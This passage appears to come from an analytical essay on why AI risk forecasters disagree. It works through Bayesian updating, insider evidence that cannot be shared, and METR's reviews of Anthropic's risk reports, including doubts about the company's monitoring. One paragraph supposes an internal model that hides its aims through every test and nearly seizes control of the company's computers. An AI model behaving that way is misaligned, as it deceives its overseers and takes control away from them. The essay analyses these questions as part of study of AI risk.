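| At least one of a wider set of severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
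| At least one of the same harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The wider set includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group.

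They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

The near-agreement over a thousand years does little to reduce the original dispute, because the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100 and the skeptics expected most of it later. But the table shows that the skeptics didn't consider AI harmless. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk was a high risk.

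That also makes it unlikely that the forecasters disagree because their values differ. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The definition of catastrophe explains part of the gap between the forecasters, and most of the rest seems to come from causal premises about how quickly powerful AI would lead to disaster and what might stop it.

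### Starting from survival or from extinction

The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent that many large animals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent.

A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that the two sides also multiplied different probabilities. Skeptics asked what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group asked what would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, the probability of extinction is about 0.1%. If survival requires five steps, each with a 95% chance given the ones before, the probability of extinction is about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, although no step in either calculation looks extreme.

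Both calculations are valid, and someone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from each. The forecasters' answers depended on which outcome they took as the default, and nothing they read could settle which default was right. This looks like a difference in priors. Private information could also explain part of it, if superforecasters have learned from years of forecasting that dramatic change is rare. But they told their opponents about this experience, so it should have shifted the estimates of anyone who shared their prior and trusted their judgment.

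The groups also disagreed about what new evidence would mean. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that this kind of disagreement can prevent people from agreeing even if they see all the same data. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

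The two groups also differed over how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 experts would agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Such agreement would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 2% but leave the skeptics' median unchanged. Skeptics said that a real demonstration of dangerous behavior would affect them much more than a theory would.

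### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was about people like themselves. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. If that happened, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. One skeptic, called Gus, explained, "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating".

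Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple conformity. They think that if people the participants trust changed their minds, participants would take it as a sign of important new evidence. This inference follows Feldman's principle that evidence of evidence is evidence, but each side applied it mainly to its own experts.

The skeptics' estimates are consistent with only a very small chance that the concerned group was right. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 1% chance that the concerned group's 20% is the right estimate given everything both sides know. The skeptic's own estimate must then be at least 0.2% (1% of 20%). The median skeptic ended at 0.12%, and so could give the concerned group at most a 0.6% chance of being right. For the skeptic with the lowest final forecast, 0.0001%, the maximum is 1 in 200,000.

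The concerned group's estimates allow a much higher chance that the other group is right. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% could give the skeptics a 50% chance of being right and put the risk at 40% if they are wrong. Even the highest final estimate, 55%, is compatible with a 45% chance that the skeptics are right.

A poor record of catastrophe warnings, for which Blake gave the Y2K computer bug as an example, would justify a forecast of 0.6% only if no more than about one in 170 such warnings had deserved belief. Rosenberg and colleagues report no such count. The superforecasters' own record doesn't justify this much confidence either. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days, while the catastrophe question covers 77 years. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records on short-run questions.

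Some skeptics may have used 0.1% loosely to mean "very unlikely". If they meant it literally, a self-favouring prior that extends to one's own group explains the figure better than anything they knew about AI.

### What the sample can support

The organizers chose these forecasters because they disagreed. The skeptics had also taken part in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so their group excluded anyone the tournament's arguments had persuaded. The study shows that some informed people still disagree widely after long discussion, but it can't show how common this is.

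The concerned group also wasn't representative of AI experts in general. Its median estimate of existential catastrophe started at 25%, while the median AI expert in the tournament put extinction at 3%. Each side had only 11 people, so its median was one person's forecast, and a single change of mind could shift it.

### Events since 2023

According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that the tournament's experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated near-term AI progress. It also found that the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Math Olympiad in 2025, five years earlier than the experts had forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had.

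This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI, and especially weakens their argument that 2100 is too soon for the worst outcomes. It is weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone, because both groups already expected such AI this century.

Even a dramatic advance in AI might matter little to the dispute. One of the 2023 questions was whether an AI system would be responsible by 2030 for solving at least one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. The participants predicted that if it happened, their median estimates of catastrophe would be 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics, the same as at the end of the study.

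The METR question and most of the others run until 2030, and the superforecaster question needs a new survey. The institute has created panels of experts and skilled forecasters to predict AI progress, according to *About FRI*. Such panels can show who forecasts AI well over a few years. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much weight to give a good short-term record when the same people forecast the year 2100.

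People who are new to the subject change their estimates more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk and argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. The audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

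| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to attend, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and only two of the ten experts changed their estimates. Still, the pattern fits the 2023 study, in which people who already knew the arguments hardly changed their views when they heard them again.

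Before the talk, people's estimates did not depend significantly on how familiar they were with the subject. Afterward, the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of people who had known the arguments for longer. These results suggest that the newcomers were not just catching up on evidence that the experts already had, because then they should have ended closer to the experts.

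## AI risk camps that claim evidence they cannot share

The forecasters in the 2023 study argued mostly from public material. But AI companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use and publish little about how they trained them. Someone who has seen such a model can answer an argument about AI risk by citing evidence that nobody else in the conversation can examine.

### What people say they have seen

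Staff at AI companies make the most direct claims of this kind. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the company's record in a public reply to a critic. He wrote that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards "because we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. He did not say what the results were. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), reprints the reply.

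Other claims rest on years of experience. In the same reply, Amodei wrote that a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it is at the frontier, and called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues, among other things, that the company's history with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have severe harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed. It is harder for a company to pass on a sense of which test results to trust than to publish the results themselves.

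Skeptics also cite experience, usually of watching AI fail. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt produced only 15% of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye called the results "underwhelming". An engineer who has spent a year correcting an AI's code has the same kind of evidence, but while Owen and Bye published theirs, the engineer's is spread across thousands of small failures in an employer's private files.

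### How strong the evidence would have to be

In the 2023 study, the median skeptic ended at a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and the median concerned forecaster at 20%. In odds, these are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. Evidence that moved someone from the skeptic's estimate to the concerned forecaster's would need a likelihood ratio of 832/4, or 208. If such evidence were certain to appear when a catastrophe was coming, it could have at most a 0.48% chance of appearing when one was not.

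Eight weaker pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, could add up to this, since 2⁸ is 256, but only if they were independent given the outcome. Eight observations of the same model by the same team would rarely be independent.

Much of what companies know privately is about how fast AI is improving, and learning it can raise a skeptic's estimate of the risk by only a limited amount. Learning a fact can multiply someone's probability of anything else by at most 1/q, where q is the probability they gave the fact beforehand. Suppose a skeptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the probability of a sudden acceleration in AI research at 4%. Learning of such an acceleration could raise their probability of catastrophe to at most 3%, and only if they believed catastrophe was impossible without it. To reach 20%, they would have to learn something they had thought at most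 0.6% likely.

Evidence of dangerous abilities would not be enough either. The median skeptic in 2023 expected their estimate of the risk to rise only to 1% even if METR, which tests AI models, found all three abilities the study asked about. Learning of that result privately should not move a skeptic any further than a public announcement would.

The best candidates are observations about the last steps to catastrophe. Suppose an internal model had hidden its aims through every test, tried to seize control of the company's computers and nearly succeeded. This would be strong evidence, but a skeptic might think it had a 2% chance of happening even in a world that avoided catastrophe. The likelihood ratio could then be at most 50, and the skeptic's probability of catastrophe would end below 6%.

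The engineer's evidence is weaker still, because present-day failures are compatible with a catastrophe decades later. If AI agents were certain to be clumsy in 2026 in a world that avoids catastrophe by 2100, and 50% likely to be in a world that doesn't, seeing them fail would give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of safety. That would lower a concerned forecaster's probability of catastrophe from 20% to 11%. To lower it to 0.12%, the failures would have to be almost impossible in a world heading for catastrophe.

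When the evidence is secret, the hearer gets only a report of it. The more the hearer suspects that the speaker would have said the same thing without the evidence, the less the report should persuade them, however strong the evidence is.

| Chance of hearing the alarm if no catastrophe is coming | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest new estimate for someone at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.2% |
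| 1% | 100 | 11% |
| 0.48% | 208 | 20% |

Suppose a skeptic thinks that one insider in ten would sound the alarm whatever they had seen. The most alarming report imaginable from one insider could then multiply the skeptic's estimate by almost ten, so the skeptic should not ignore it, but the resulting estimate can still be only about 1%.

### Whether a report moves the people who hear it

The agreement theorems also suggest ways to check whether the two camps still disagree because of private evidence. If they do, trusted reports should change the views of people who hear them, and people with the same access to evidence should agree. Neither side should be able to predict which way the other will next change its view, and publishing the evidence should bring outsiders' views closer to those of insiders.

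A trusted outsider can review private evidence and report conclusions from it, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, to avoid helping other AI developers.

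Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all six authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

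Lifland and colleagues learned from METR's evidence without seeing most of it. One of their methods resembles the way Ann and Ben crossed out states. They took the simulated futures from their existing model and kept only those that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration due to AI, 1.7 times the historical rate. In the median remaining future, AI could replace the best researchers by February 2027.

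Lifland and colleagues may have revised their views too far. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. If a reader starts at 4%, and thinks METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it were not, the reader's odds rise from 4:96 to 32:96, or only 25%. To pass 50%, the report would have to be more than 24 times as probable if the acceleration were real as if it were not. METR's main measurement, based on benchmark scores, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. But Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence, and their model may be less reliable because it gave so little chance to what seems to have happened.

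Readers may also count the report more than once. Someone who hears about the acceleration from METR, then from the AI Futures Project, and then from a blogger who has read both should adjust their odds for METR's private data only once.

In the theory, insiders must also update on what outsiders believe. An insider can reasonably discount what outsiders thought before they heard the report. But if a well-informed outsider trusts the insider, takes the report into account and still gives a much lower estimate, the insider has learned that the outsider has contrary evidence or a different prior. Insiders who attribute every such reply to ignorance are ignoring the possibility of contrary evidence.

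Anthropic has responded to outside criticism on narrower points. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the company's February 2026 risk report and found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This shows that the company could correct its evidence, but not that its staff changed their estimates of the danger.

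### People with the same access

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate.

This differs from the AI Futures Project's estimate a few weeks later, but that estimate was for Anthropic, so they could both be right about their own laboratory. Each company's report is still evidence that the other should use when estimating how much AI speeds up AI research in general. When METR included models from all developers in its calculation, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other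 companies' models.

Two statements from the same laboratory make a better test. About six weeks after Google DeepMind's report, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that a major factor in its growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could be a major factor without speeding up progress if it replaced gains that used to come from elsewhere, and the laboratory may also have learned something in those six weeks. Still, someone who heard only the first statement would form a very different picture from someone who heard only the second. An insider who cannot share the data should at least give a number and say what it measures.

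People who had seen Anthropic's data gave similar numerical estimates. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

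They still disagreed about what the number meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two people whose estimates differ only slightly can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

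Outsiders' forecasts had been much further from Anthropic's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. People who got access to the data changed their minds and ended up near Anthropic's estimate, so private information seems to explain a good part of the disagreement about how fast the company is progressing.

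### Whether the next move is predictable

Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised anyone. Insiders had already been saying publicly that what they knew made them expect dangerous AI soon. Outsiders could therefore have predicted how the evidence would affect someone who saw it, and should have changed their beliefs accordingly before seeing it themselves.

A rational person cannot predict which way they will next change their mind, so an outsider who thinks "I would be more worried if I saw what they have seen" should be more worried now. The argument depends on what insiders said before they had access. If they were already alarmed when they joined, outsiders can learn little about the secret data from their alarm.

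The AI Futures Project's record gives a rough check on whether its forecasts drift in a predictable direction. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's timelines became slightly shorter in August. The November update shortened them again, by much more.

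Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of a bias, because they would happen one time in four if each move were equally likely to be earlier or later. The group's record also didn't make a large move toward earlier dates easy to predict. In February 2026, the group had compared events with *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

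This test also works poorly on median dates, because they can move predictably even when a forecaster makes no mistake. If a forecaster gives an event a constant 2% chance of happening each month, the median date is always about 34 months away, so it moves a month later with every month that passes without the event. The test does work for the probability of a fixed event, such as a catastrophe by 2100.

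If a concerned researcher can predict that skeptics will still put the risk below 1% after each new demonstration, the skeptics may be giving such evidence too little weight, or they may have a different prior. The same may be true of the researcher if skeptics can predict that each failed demonstration will leave the researcher just as worried.

### When companies publish what they know

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before it is trained to be an assistant, and companies rarely release it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" in the curve over roughly the past year.

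Anthropic released its own curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation Anthropic used to train its models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

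Outsiders' estimates were mostly too high, whereas independent errors would have fallen on both sides of the truth. The outsiders had probably shared a mistaken assumption, and averaging more of their estimates would not have removed the resulting error. In this case, insiders did know something important that outsiders could not work out for themselves.

Outsiders reacted to the figures within a day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called them really bad news for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, clusters too small to monitor may be able to train dangerous ones. Another user was less swayed, replying that Kaplan had written only about most of the models and that the strongest could have used more computation.

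Neither reaction shows that the release brought the two camps closer to agreeing on the risk of catastrophe. Cheaper training gives someone who already fears powerful AI another reason to worry. A skeptic who thinks killing everyone would be very hard, however little a model costs to train, has little reason to change their estimate. As with the questions in the 2023 study, the same fact can raise one side's estimate and leave the other's almost unchanged.

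Outsiders can make this test more useful by specifying beforehand which data would change their minds. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks companies to publish how they measure improvements in their algorithms. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, and Davidson thinks the data would help people judge whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. If a company published the data and the person who had asked for it did not change their mind, private information would no longer explain their disagreement.

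### METR's reading of the withheld report

A company that won't publish its evidence can let someone else examine it and publish a verdict, as Anthropic did with its August 2026 risk report. The public version of the report has 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

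Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

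For a reader who trusts the reviewers, the verdict supports Anthropic's rating, but the reason for it implies that the rating may not hold for more capable models. The reviewers also wrote that examples withheld from the public had made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. That reader can therefore lower their opinion of the monitoring without seeing the examples.

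The verdict should reassure them more if the reviewers would probably have noticed a higher risk, but Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk was higher than Anthropic said, and that METR would endorse a correct "low" rating 95% of the time. If METR would also endorse a mistaken "low" rating 50% of the time, its endorsement lowers the reader's 20% to 12%. If METR were just as honest but would endorse a mistaken rating only 5% of the time, its endorsement would lower the 20% to about 1%.

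Readers also can't tell how the withheld examples would fit with their own knowledge. A security engineer might recognize an apparently minor failure as a sign of a serious one, just as the cancelled train changed the meaning of the suspect's alibi. METR's summary gives only METR's interpretation of the examples, so an engineer reading it can't make that connection.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. If the reviewers would have written the same thing without the veto right, a favorable review is just as likely to appear with it, and its likelihood ratio is the same. The right matters more when readers look at a series of reviews, because five favorable ones are less reassuring if nobody knows how many unfavorable ones the company blocked. Reviewers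 might also soften their conclusions to avoid a veto, and readers could not see that either.

METR's earlier review shows why the reasons for a verdict matter even when the verdict is clear. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Readers already knew about the lack of public reports, so they would count it twice if they treated METR's agreement as entirely new evidence.

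Readers of the November study of Anthropic's progress had to rely more on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

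Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust them to make the right call on hard scientific questions. Scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. This would remove doubt about the evaluators' judgment and leave only doubt about their honesty. Cotra also points out that published evidence creates common knowledge between companies, which can't easily share such details with competitors in private.

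Some people do not trust METR enough to accept its verdict. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough and has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

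These ties affect the credibility of some of METR's statements more than others. If they make METR reluctant to embarrass Anthropic, its agreement that the risk is low deserves less weight, but its criticism of the monitoring deserves more, since a friendly reviewer would be less likely to criticize without good reason. If METR's staff and their friends at Anthropic instead share a belief that AI is advancing dangerously fast, METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration deserves less weight. An outsider who knows only that the ties exist cannot tell which correction to make.

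### Interest, selection and different priors

Skeptics have good reason to discount what company staff say, because the staff have a financial interest in what people believe. Cotra notes that employees gain far more from going faster than outside scientists do, which could bias them toward finding their products safe. A warning about what a company's models can do may also benefit the company by making customers and investors think the models are powerful.

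Anthropic's best answer is to point to measures it took at its own expense. Amodei wrote that the biological safeguards and several others had been commercially costly. A company that had seen no worrying results would have less reason to pay for such measures, so they are better evidence than a statement that costs nothing. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them.

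Self-interest cannot explain everything that insiders report. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the November study but took no payment from the company, and METR's team changed its mind about the acceleration. Google DeepMind had a commercial reason to advertise rapid progress, but it did not report faster progress than usual.

Selection may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, so its staff would hold unusual views even if they never saw any secret data. Suppose a group of insiders put the risk of catastrophe at 15% before they were hired and now put it at 20%. The evidence they have seen since then would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A skeptic who compared an estimate of 0.12% with the insiders' 20% and attributed the whole difference to private evidence would overestimate its likelihood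 ratio by a factor of about 150.

Insiders are also not always free to speak. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions that Kokotajlo's ability to speculate in public was limited while he worked at OpenAI, before he founded the AI Futures Project. The public therefore hears a filtered sample of opinions from inside a company, and outsiders rarely know which way that sample is biased. Comparing the same people's estimates before and after they get access avoids most of this problem, which is why METR's change of mind is more informative than the opinion of someone who was always alarmed.

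Researchers concerned about AI risk also have reason to discount a skeptic's experience. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with vastly more computing power. An engineer who has watched a released model fail therefore knows little about what an unreleased one can do. The skeptic can reply that some insiders have seen the limits too, since Google DeepMind still needed people for most code changes.

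Even if the two sides trusted each other, they could still have different priors. An insider's estimate of 20% combines the insider's evidence with their prior, so a hearer who doesn't know the prior can't work out what the evidence contributed. As in Sethi and Yildiz's model, some private information then stays private even though everyone reports their beliefs honestly.

Insiders can avoid this by reporting how far the evidence moved them instead of their final probability. If someone at an AI company says, "What I have seen tripled my odds of a catastrophe", and both camps fully trust the statement and treat the evidence in the same way, the median skeptic would move from 0.12% to 0.36% and the median concerned forecaster from 20% to 43%. Both would have fully accounted for evidence that neither has seen, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about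 43, and their odds would still differ by a factor of 208.
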